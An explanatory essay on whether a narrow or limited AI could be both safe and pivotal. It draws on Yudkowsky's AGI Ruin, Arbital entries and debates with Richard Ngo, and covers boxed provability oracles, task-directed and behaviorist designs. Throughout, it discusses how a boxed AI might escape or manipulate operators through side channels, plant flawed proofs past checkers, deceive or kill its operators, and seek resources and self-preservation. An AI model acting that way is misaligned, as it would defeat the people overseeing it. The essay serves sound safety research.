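# Whether a narrow AI system can be both safe and useful enough to change the course of AI development

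## What "narrow", "safe" and "pivotal" mean here

Researchers usually divide artificial intelligence into narrow and general systems. A narrow AI, such as a chess engine or an image classifier, has strong abilities in one or a few domains. A general AI (often "AGI", for artificial general intelligence) can learn and act across roughly the range of domains that humans can. Many people who work on AI safety expect a general AI far more able than humans to be very dangerous if it pursues the wrong aims. Some of them hope that narrow systems can do the important work instead, at least for a while. They hope that a narrow system would be much safer than a general one, and that it could still do something that lowers the danger from every later AI.

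The second part matters because a safe AI does not stop other people from building an unsafe one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is safe, but building one does nothing to stop a laboratory's competitors. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Those figures are his guess, but the argument only requires that somebody will eventually build the dangerous system if nothing prevents it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent it by legally capping the computation that goes into AI. Under his plan, narrow systems must still be useful, but they need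 not stop the dangerous ones by themselves.

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it on. This is difficult because developers make a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well on some measure, rather than by writing its aims into it directly. As Aguirre stresses, nobody can then tell from those numbers what the system will do to get its results. People also have very different standards for calling an AI "aligned". *AGI Ruin* sets a low one. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment difficult, he means that developers are not on course to meet even that standard.

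Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in a wiki where Yudkowsky set down much of his theory of alignment, compares a machine for making paperclips, a machine for making diamonds and a machine for keeping a single button pressed as long as possible. More matter and energy would serve all three goals. Even the third machine could use them to build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists the usual steps as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The claim is about most goals by default, so one exception does not refute it. It also doesn't assume a separate desire for power, just as people buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they want tickets. But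 a program will pursue computing power as a means only if it somehow represents that it is a program and does better with more computing power, or if training has rewarded steps of that kind.

A narrow goal does not make a system safe by itself. Keeping one button pressed is about as narrow as a goal can be, but a sufficiently capable system with that goal would still have reason to seize resources. Narrow understanding might make a system safer, which is one reason to distinguish which kind of narrowness a proposal involves.

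### Narrow in what respect, and safe in what way

A system may be narrow in its domain, which is the ordinary sense of narrow AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks and have to retrain for new ones.

The limit may instead be on the task. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* gives the example of an agent whose operators authorise it only to prove or disprove the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture about the prime numbers). Such an agent might have very wide abilities, and its safety then depends on whether it keeps to its task. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* describes a case where this fails. An organisation believes it has built an AI that carries out limited tasks, but because of an obscure error, the system's real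 goal is now a good score in the memory that records its performance, and it would turn as much matter as possible into copies of that score.

The limit may instead be on agency, the degree to which a system chooses actions over time to bring about outcomes in the world. A passive "oracle" that only answers questions has little agency, even if it knows about everything. In practice, a system can have one of these properties without the other. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre gives the example of an auction-bidding bot, which acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. He puts the greatest danger where autonomy, generality and high intelligence meet, which he compares to a pet tiger, but he does not claim that systems outside that overlap are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw.

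Yudkowsky uses "limited AI" to mean a system whose builders deliberately restrict what it can think about, aim at or do. Such a system may still be general and powerful, so it need not be narrow in the way AlphaGo is. One of his examples could design and build molecular machinery but could not model human minds in any detail.

"Safe" also has two senses. A passively safe system, such as Google Maps, is too weak to do great harm whatever its goals. Other systems would be able to do great harm but would refrain because of their design, which has to keep working for as long as the system runs. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares these systems to nuclear reactor cores, which melt down if the properties that hold the reaction in check fail. A mistake about a system's goals does little harm if the system is passively safe, but may be fatal otherwise. Putting a strong system inside a secure box is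 an attempt to make such a mistake less dangerous by limiting how the system can affect the outside world, without making it weaker.

### The pivotal act

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An existential catastrophe is the negative counterpart. Effects that distant can't be measured, but the definition still excludes almost everything that happens this century except what decides whether civilisation survives and what becomes of it. In practice, the test is whether the act makes the best strategy afterwards drastically different from the best strategy before.

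One of Yudkowsky's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software (brain emulation) at ten thousand times normal speed. Each day outside gives them about 27 years of work. They might still fail to solve alignment, but he counts the act as pivotal because they would no longer be racing against everybody else. He does not count curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. His borderline cases are a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

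Yudkowsky calls the definition guarded because he drew it narrowly and asks people not to stretch it, which he expects them to be tempted to do. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment, because he knows he can finish that paper. So he argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on economic growth, and growth is only one of many influences on peace, so the effect on the risk of an arms race is tiny. Yudkowsky regards this step, in which a project contributes to "a large pool of goodness", as the mark of a strained argument. The emulated researchers are different because they would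 not exist without the AI.

He also compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. Dealing continues until someone draws a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a disaster), or a card that stops the deal. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards. Companies may want voice assistants more than general AI, or build them sooner, but the dealing continues afterwards. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would matter enormously, for better or worse. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. A card that slowed the deal by 1 per cent would not be, nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though Yudkowsky calls the latter highly desirable.

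The definition is easiest to attack over the 51 per cent card, since forty such cards would raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent. A commenter replying to Raemon (2022), *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, objects that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. He argues that engineers make a nuclear plant safe with many layers of defence and seldom with one grand intervention. Another commenter answers that general lessons about complex systems reveal little about this particular one, and that no smooth process is on course to take the world from 2022 to a good future without some deliberate, major step. They disagree about whether small improvements will accumulate fast enough, a factual question that the definition cannot settle. Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, concludes only that people who dislike the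 concept should stop using the word rather than water it down.

In older texts, "pivotal" can refer to any decisive event, including a catastrophe. By late 2021, researchers had narrowed it to decisively good events, because they had no precise word for those. Raemon dates the original entry to 2015 and says he only began to hear the phrase in 2020, after which it spread quickly with MIRI's published conversations of 2021. He thinks most people picked it up from context, and some now apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Delay alone doesn't meet the definition, although a commenter notes that it can be enough when someone has a plan that needs just that much time. Other writers use the word slightly differently. Andrew Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses "pivotal act" for a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer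 one, while *AGI Ruin* uses "pivotal use" for a task that prevents other people from building a misaligned AGI. Such prevention is the most common example of a pivotal act, but the Arbital definition doesn't require it.

### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue that applies these ideas to a safe-sounding proposal. Alice suggests an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong.

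Bob's first worry is that the builders may get the goals wrong and give the system a goal other than answering questions. Alice would seal it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link to Earth. Bob replies that the currents in its circuits affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, and that people are poor judges of how a much smarter system could use this. Alice then proposes running it inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware. It could still manipulate the humans who read its answers, and even if nobody tells it about humans, it may work out a good deal about them from its own code. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive, because their timing also carries information.

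By now the system can output only a few bits, so Alice wants to use them to learn which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob does not trust the answer, because if the system's goals are wrong, even one bit of advice could steer the world toward a hostile AI.

Alice's last version removes the need to trust the AI. The humans choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A formal proof is a list of steps that a simple program can check one at a time. This checker reports 1 if the AI's proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys both the checker and the proof, so the humans see only the 1 or 0. Provided the checker is sound, the AI cannot produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof, but it can withhold a proof it could have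 given. Bob concedes that the complete system might work.

Bob then says that the device is useless. Alice proposes asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the device could push mathematics ahead by two hundred years. That is again an input into a large pool, and Bob doubts that much of it would reach alignment research, where most of the effort goes into working out which theorems to state. He estimates that if the box had been available from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month. Alice then offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, for instance about the design of future AIs, but this reopens the rich channel of influence that she had spent the whole conversation closing.

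Bob's estimate is one group's impression of its own work, and the device may be more useful than the Riemann example suggests. One reader commented under the dialogue that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Many practical engineering problems take that form. According to another comment, a user can recover an entire solution by asking whether one exists that begins with 1 or with 0, then doing the same for each later digit. But an AI that sometimes declined to answer could then influence which solution the user got, which makes this use less safe. Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will let developers prove facts about complex programs, such as that a human can always shut them down. That use is more relevant to AI safety, but someone would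 still have to state the right theorem about a real system, and a developer who didn't want the proof could run an unverified system anyway.

The conclusion in *Pivotal act* applies to the plans people have offered so far. Yudkowsky allows that a reader may think of an extremely clever use for the oracle tomorrow, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority. But he rejects building the oracle in the hope that somebody else will find a use for it.

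### The double test and the open problem

Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* turns the lesson into a test for any proposed alternative to an aligned general AI. The alternative has to be easier or safer than the easiest version of aligning an AI that can perform a pivotal act. It also has to change the overall situation enough that its success would leave a clear path to a good outcome. The provability oracle meets the safety condition but wouldn't change the overall situation. An AI that builds its own nanotechnology and shuts down every dangerous project would change it, but aligning that AI is the problem the alternative was supposed to avoid.

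Both requirements are comparative. In the dialogue, Bob says that an oracle only 0.01 per cent safer than an AI that acts in the world, or 99.9 per cent as hard to build, would not be worth the usefulness it gives up. How much extra safety is enough therefore depends on how dangerous the pivotal AI would be. Someone who thinks that aligning it is nearly hopeless should be willing to give up much more usefulness for a safer design than someone who thinks that aligning it would merely take a lot of resources. Proposing that humanity build only provability oracles does not help either, because if humanity could coordinate well enough to keep to that rule indefinitely, the safety would come mainly from the rule and the oracle would add little.

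*Relevant powerful agent* calls an AI relevant if its abilities and permitted tasks are enough to change this larger situation. It poses the open problem of describing a limited AI that is both relevant and significantly easier to handle than a general one. The finished state of the AI's task might be unusually easy to specify, which leaves less room for the system to satisfy the wording and miss the point. The AI might run on a well-understood algorithm that does not modify itself. Or it might have so few options that people can check them all, including a solution they could not have found alone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, would instead ask for a safe system nearly as efficient as any unsafe one that developers could build with the same technology. Yudkowsky himself had stopped expecting help from weak systems by the time of *AGI Ruin*, where he holds that nothing weak enough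 to be passively safe could perform a pivotal act.

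## The view that no AI is weak enough to be safe and strong enough to matter

Yudkowsky makes his case against weak systems in six of the numbered points of *AGI Ruin*. Put together, they form an argument with five steps:

1. Once one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will be able to within a few years, and one of them will do it unless something stops them.
2. Stopping all of them takes a great deal of power, because they will resist and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
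3. If people could do this without AI, they could do it today, and they can't.
4. The AI therefore has to do something that people could not do themselves and were not close to working out.
5. An AI that can do that is not safe through weakness.

On this view, no use of AI is both weak enough to be passively safe and strong enough to be pivotal, so whoever builds a pivotal AI will have to rely on its design for safety.

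Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. A pocket calculator, for example, does things that no person can do, and it is harmless. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that the required abilities are dangerous, and his reason is mainly how abilities generalise.

He used to call the problem the trade-off between safe and useful. People keep asking him why developers don't use AI only for some job that seems safe. Sometimes he answers that the job takes more powerful thinking than it seems to. More often he answers, as he does about the sponge, that doing only that job would not stop a competitor. He thinks one such job, having GPT-4 supply scientifically literate arguments on Twitter about everything, would be cool but would not stop anybody.

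Yudkowsky made a similar point in a September 2021 debate about alignment with Richard Ngo, a researcher working on AI governance. He said he could easily write a program that safely printed a high-level plan for saving the world: "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A plan that would work is hard to find, and he thinks any system able to find one would be dangerous.

### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating, molecular-scale machines and release them into the open air to melt every GPU in the world (the chips on which developers train most modern AI) and nothing else. He does not propose doing this, and aligning the machines would be needlessly difficult because they would have to cope with the full complexity of the outside world. He uses the example to show roughly how much power and AI intelligence it would take to stop everybody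 else.

Every pivotal act Yudkowsky knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss, so he chose an example he could disown. When someone is outraged at the idea of melting the GPUs, he can reply that he doesn't advocate it and that it is only a "mild overestimate" of the power required. *AGI Ruin* points out that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that works, and he could no longer disown it. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align and just as far outside the Overton window, but he did not say what it was.

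Yudkowsky also uses the example as a quick test of alignment proposals. He asks how a technique would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, it then becomes clear that either the system could not do anything so powerful or it would not be easy to align.

Yudkowsky won't name the act he has in mind, so nobody else can check his estimate, and it matters whether something smaller would be enough. Ngo suggested that an AI could monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Alternatively, it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He added that the AI would do so little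 of the work that people could start now, though he asked readers not to try because he expects it to backfire badly. He also said that sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers just about the worst domain to try to align.

His second reply applies better to arguments than to demonstrations. An experiment in which an AI visibly deceives its operators might persuade a government even if the AI has no superhuman skill in persuasion. But people could run such an experiment without a powerful AI. It would also have to frighten several governments into acting together and continuing to do so.

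The power required in step 2 also depends on facts about industry. In comments on a document that Ngo wrote later that month, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard it would be for governments to restrict AI. Yudkowsky compared a ban on AI to a ban on advanced metalworking, and thought it would take credible threats of military action against former allies. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a manufacturer of lithography machines. He guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, it would take between two and ten years to rebuild their capability. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and revised his view somewhat, allowing that controlling AI chips might require cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. He still expects governments to fall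 short of that.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate how abilities generalise. A developer who trains a system to drive red cars will also teach it to drive blue ones, because every good method of driving a red car works on a blue car too. The developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability, and getting it to refuse reliably would be an alignment problem. In the same way, he expects an AI good enough to design molecular machinery to have most of the abilities it needs to outwit its operators, whether or not anybody wanted that.

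Yudkowsky told Ngo that somebody could certainly build a red-only driver in principle. His claim is about what gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's numbers during training, will find first. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and he thinks training will usually find a set of general methods that work on all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. Those methods then work on other problems as well.

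Yudkowsky draws part of his evidence from human history. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outmanoeuvring one another, and the brains it shaped later built nuclear power plants. He also points to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for.

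The evidence against this view comes from AI systems that did not generalise. Ngo lists chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding, all areas where AI succeeded while being nowhere near general. Yudkowsky agreed that AI systems could already outperform people at quite a few tasks without being able even to try to take over the world. So the analogy can't hold for every pair of abilities. The view needs it to hold for the particular abilities that a pivotal act requires, which experiments on confining ability can partly test.

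*AGI Ruin* gives another reason to expect a pivotal system to generalise. A program can learn Go by playing itself, because losing does no harm. A developer can't make a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, or a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs, because people would notice. The system therefore has to learn in a setting where it can fail often and safely, then succeed in a very different one. An ability that transfers that far is hard to call narrow, though it might still stay within engineering, since applying what it learned from simulated molecules to real ones is a different step from applying it to people.

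### Mathematics, science and nanotechnology

Ngo's doubts in the dialogue were mostly about whether intelligence and agency have to go together. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his replies there as his main argument, because each one responds to whatever point the other person is having trouble with.

Their exchange depends on a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. A shallow system has memorised many patterns and fails on problems even slightly unlike those it has seen. A deep system uses general problem-solving methods that also work on unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as shallow. Ngo thought there was a continuous range between the two, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level.

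Ngo first asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. It didn't. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, he thought, developers could plausibly save the world by building a shallow mind that learned huge numbers of simple proof patterns through self-play and made up for its lack of understanding with a wide memory and a deep search. An outer program would have to direct the search, but it might not need to be able to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky was not sure that any of this would work.

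He said he would be "extremely interested" in a pivotal act that consisted only of proofs, and said much the same about one that needed only superb pattern recognition. As with the provability oracle, he knew of no such act. In his comments on Ngo's document, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery. He regards these as different orders of problem, and thinks it is no coincidence that only the second could lead to a pivotal act. His view therefore already allowed for results like the new mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

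When Ngo asked about science, Yudkowsky gave several reasons for thinking it more dangerous than mathematics. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. The AI also needs a model of the real world to form hypotheses about it. It usually has to design experiments too, which means choosing actions for their effects. Developers could leave out some of these tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be more dangerous than one doing pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one doing active science. Again, he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

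Ngo argued that people are a misleading guide to how AI will develop. Evolution did a great deal to make us good at seeking power, because our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and lived in groups that rewarded it, but very little to make us good at science. Training a network on scientific problems rewards different things, so Ngo expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power. He described an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which could reason very well for that long but would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month because it had never needed a long-term memory. Yudkowsky counted such limits among his own tactics for reducing danger, but he did not trust them to hold. As he remembered it, one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces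 of text) had gone on to handle passages of 4,000.

Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that it would be easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of skill at science than one with that level of skill at taking over the world. But he thought that people who did not know what the two skills had in common would overestimate how different they were. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

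These two biases work in opposite directions, so only a detailed account of the abilities could show which is larger. Yudkowsky would not give a full one in public, because a correct description of what GPT-like systems lacked might help somebody build AGI, and he did not want to win the debate with an incorrect one. His reason may be good, but his silence leaves others unable to check one of the most important parts of his argument.

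The hardest case for both of them was an AI that was superhuman only at designing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky raised the possibility and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". Such a system might solve engineering problems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no grasp of the wider world. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already solved its problem with less general intelligence than he might have guessed. If designing nanotechnology were the same kind of problem, a successor to AlphaFold might do it and be just as safe.

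Yudkowsky explained why he doubted this in a later conversation with Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He expected nanotechnology to need new concepts, just as engineers had needed the mathematics of heat to make steam engines work well. AlphaFold had neither those concepts nor any means of inventing them. A system that could invent them would have to abandon generalisations that had worked before and decide which questions to ask, in an area where developers could not feasibly simulate a billion training examples. Yudkowsky wondered why a system that could do this would not also notice that the world contained people, or notice itself.

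Ngo expected engineers to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. For example, if they had too few simulations to train one system, they could train another to help produce more. Yudkowsky replied that engineers with too few examples to train the first system would also have too few to train the second. This is less of a problem when examples can be generated from known physical laws, as they partly can be for molecules. Still, Ngo found the position more compelling after going through the argument's steps, though he wasn't sure how much of that came from a vague sense that intelligence is magic.

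Ngo also thought that Yudkowsky's view implied an odd coincidence. If narrow AI became better at research than people of low intelligence but never matched the best scientists, its limit would fall between two groups of people whose brains are almost the same. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the limit to fall below both groups. Language models have improved enormously since 2021, but they have also become much more general, so their progress doesn't show who was right about narrow systems.

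Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, thought they disagreed about whether "deep generality" is a real property that quickly turns harmless systems into dangerous ones, and about how easily politics or harmless AI could end the period of greatest danger.

### Whether people lack insight or only time

Step 3 covers only acts that people could carry out today and acts that need an AI to think of what people can't. It leaves out acts that people may know how to do but lack the workers or the years for. Yudkowsky's emulated researchers are pivotal because of their speed, and none of them has to be cleverer than the person it was copied from. An AI that did ordinary work in enormous quantities might also be pivotal.

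Yudkowsky came close to this objection when he and Ngo discussed shallow thinking. He said an AI could perhaps be a skilled scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, and that he could not absolutely rule this out. But he compared it to guessing in 2014 what the next big surprise in AI would be, when people would have said self-driving cars and it turned out to be Go. He also doubts that science is short of labour. He thinks universities already employ huge numbers of people to write papers that add up to little, because real scientific skill passes from a few scientists to their students.

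He had told Ngo earlier that he couldn't think of anything an AI barely smarter than a human could do to change the situation, apart from building a friendly AI, which would require aligning it first. If there were such a thing, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly. His reply addresses how smart an AI is, but not how many copies there are or how fast they run.

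The labour objection seriously weakens step 4, since the AI may not need to work out anything new. It weakens the conclusion less, because a million competent workers with the same bad aim could do great harm even if none was brilliant. Some kinds of work might stay harmless at any scale, but it is easy to misjudge which. For example, checking software for errors sounds safe, but it also produces a list of ways to break into computers.

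How much time people have depends on step 1. Yudkowsky told Ngo that even if things went well, AGI would stay limited to a few groups for only three months to two years. That assumes competitors can quickly copy or rediscover the leader's work. If the leader relied on an insight that others missed, or on skills that didn't spread to other groups, it might stay ahead for much longer, and a slower act would be enough. Ngo expected the first systems at roughly human level to create great wealth and useful science, and to make people take AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected that period to last less than five years. Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but agreed to work within it for the rest of the conversation.

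### Proving a negative

*AGI Ruin* states the conclusion in two ways. Yudkowsky first says that nobody has named a pivotal weak act because "nothing like that exists". He later writes that people have looked for such acts and that none are known. The second claim is much easier to defend, because nobody can check every possible use of AI, and people searching within the same small community probably share some blind spots. The lack of public proposals is also poor evidence that no such act exists, since anybody who found a drastic act that worked would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky does about his own.

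The stronger version rests on an argument as well as a failed search. An AI that can stop every rival laboratory by force must be able to get past the defences of large, well-funded organisations. Its developer is one of these organisations, so the AI could probably get past its defences too. This is a good reason to doubt that any forceful act could be passively safe. It has less bearing on acts that rivals would accept willingly, such as giving them a safer method that worked as well as their own. Yudkowsky would ask why every rival would accept the method, and why people would need an AI to find it.

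The two versions lead to similar practical advice, because a developer cannot build a plan around an act that nobody has described. They differ on whether to keep looking for one, which seems like a waste of time if the stronger version is true.

### A middle range of ability

Suppose that an AI's abilities rise gradually. At some level it becomes able to do something pivotal, and at some level it becomes able to deceive or overpower the people who check its work. If it can do something pivotal first, there is a middle range in which it is strong enough to matter but can't yet deceive or overpower them. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if this range is empty or too small to use, and nobody knows where either level lies.

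One reader of the essay proposed a way to use the middle range. Developers would keep a language model about as capable as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for twenty years in a sealed environment and have it write a textbook on AI alignment. Experts would then check the proofs. The reader thought that ten Taos could probably solve alignment in that time but would find it much harder to slip a corrupted proof past the experts, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Humans also evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should overtake us at mathematics before it overtakes us at manipulation. The developers could reset the model, have it write several textbooks independently, and compare them. A deceptive model would have to plant the same subtle flaw in each one without communicating with its other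 copies.

Other readers doubted that an AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to matter. One argued that by the time an AI could design working nanotechnology, it would also be far better than people at hacking and could form detailed models of its operators. Writing the textbook might already take a dangerous level of ability, because the AI would have to understand agents and deception, which are part of the subject. The design in the textbook would also have to resist attack, so the AI would need superhuman skill in security. The defender of the proposal answered that people can be excellent at the mathematics of security without being good at deceiving others. Some readers also questioned the evolutionary argument, because people fall for fairly crude manipulation every day.

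Ngo asked whether training might produce an AI that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that such thoughts would have to be so rare that it never finished one. But this assumes that an AI that finished such a thought would succeed in killing them, and the textbook proposal is meant for an AI whose schemes would still fail.

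The AI that wrote the textbook would not be passively safe in Yudkowsky's sense, since its safety would depend on people checking its work. If developers built a powerful AI from a design with one flaw that everybody had missed, they might not get a second attempt. But the proposal does identify a possibility between a harmlessly weak AI and an aligned one, namely an AI with bad aims that is too weak to get past one particular set of checks. Its usefulness would depend on how much of its work people can verify. As with the provability oracle, a checked proof would not show that the theorem correctly describes a real AI.

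One reply to the doubters was that they assumed an AI would learn all these skills together, when developers might build one that was superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at hacking or manipulation. One doubter agreed that this might be possible, but he thought developers would have to watch the system's internal state and shape what it learned throughout training. He thought that merely sealing up a system they didn't understand would be nowhere near safe enough.

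## The view that a powerful AI could be limited to one large task

Developers who accept that no weak AI could be pivotal have to build a strong one and rely on its design for safety, but they can still try to simplify the design problem. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows its users' orders, each of which is a bounded job that can be finished with limited effort and resources. This AI is limited rather than narrow, with restrictions on its tasks and, in most versions, on what it may think about.

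The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. For example, a sovereign might work out what humans would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then act on the answer.

A task-directed AI could be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the job, although this helps only if it notices that something is unclear. The job has an end, and the AI needs only enough ability to reach it, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job may also be easier to describe. Specifying a cure for cancer that doesn't kill the patients or cause other harm is difficult, but probably easier than describing everything people value. Arbital describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

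In a discussion under that entry, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a task-directed AI. But he left some probability that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify and in keeping its goals stable when it reflects on itself. A task-directed AI needs both too, so in that case a sovereign might be only about one per cent harder. He also advises people to think about sovereigns first, because those who begin with tasks tend to miss problems that are obvious with a sovereign.

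### Choosing the least dangerous thinking

The minimality principle is a rule for deciding what the AI should do. It assumes that when people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, a little more power always brings a little more danger. The AI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AIs from destroying the world, say, six months later. A plan's danger here means the danger of the thinking it requires from the AI, so the best plan might include some alarming physical steps.

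Persuading every government to stop AI development, for example, would cause no physical damage, but the AI would have to understand people well enough to change their minds. Yudkowsky considers superhuman persuasion about the worst ability to try to align. Building molecular machines looks much more frightening, but an AI might be able to do it by reasoning only about matter.

Developers could also limit the AI's internal search for strategies. Searching every domain at once is risky because the best strategy might come from psychology or computer security. For routine work, the AI could search one domain at a time. It would need permission for any wider search, and people would check the results. Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up this approach as "don't run the search", rather than ensuring that the search returns the correct answer. If the AI never looks for ways to deceive its operators,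 they don't have to trust it to reject the ones it finds.

To apply the principle, developers have to know which thoughts are dangerous and be able to tell when the AI is having them. The proposed limits are meant to rule out whole classes of dangerous thought or action in advance.

### Keeping the AI ignorant of people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is not allowed to model minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. This AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and according to Arbital, that would probably be enough for some important pivotal acts.

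The limit is meant to remove several dangers. An AI without a detailed model of its users would find it much harder to manipulate them. If the ban also covers artificial minds, the AI would be less able to redesign itself. A very detailed model of a person might also be conscious, so an AI that tested its plans on a million such models could create and delete a million people. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". According to Arbital, a model might be conscious without being an exact copy of anybody.

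Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of MIRI, add an argument about checking an AI's work in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, after its operators have tested it on made-up cities and liked the designs. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a good-looking design is fairly strong evidence of a good one. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good to the operators, which is probably easier to find than one that is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

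They also worry about ordinary bugs. A programmer might accidentally reverse a plus or minus sign, so that the AI tries to make its goal fail. This may be harmless if the goal is to solve puzzles, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would use its detailed knowledge of what people want to deny it to them.

An AI kept ignorant of people would be less useful, though. Most useful jobs involve people somewhere, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. The AI could not help its developers work out what people value, or do much of the research on aligning later systems. It would also be harder to supervise. If people inspect an AI's thinking and reward what they like, the AI tends to learn what they like, which the limit was supposed to prevent. Operators would therefore have to choose between an AI that knows little about them and one they oversee closely.

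In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses a related proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which reveal something of what a network is computing, to check that it isn't modelling anything else. Such a model would be less effective at tricking people because it would lack a complex picture of human behaviour.

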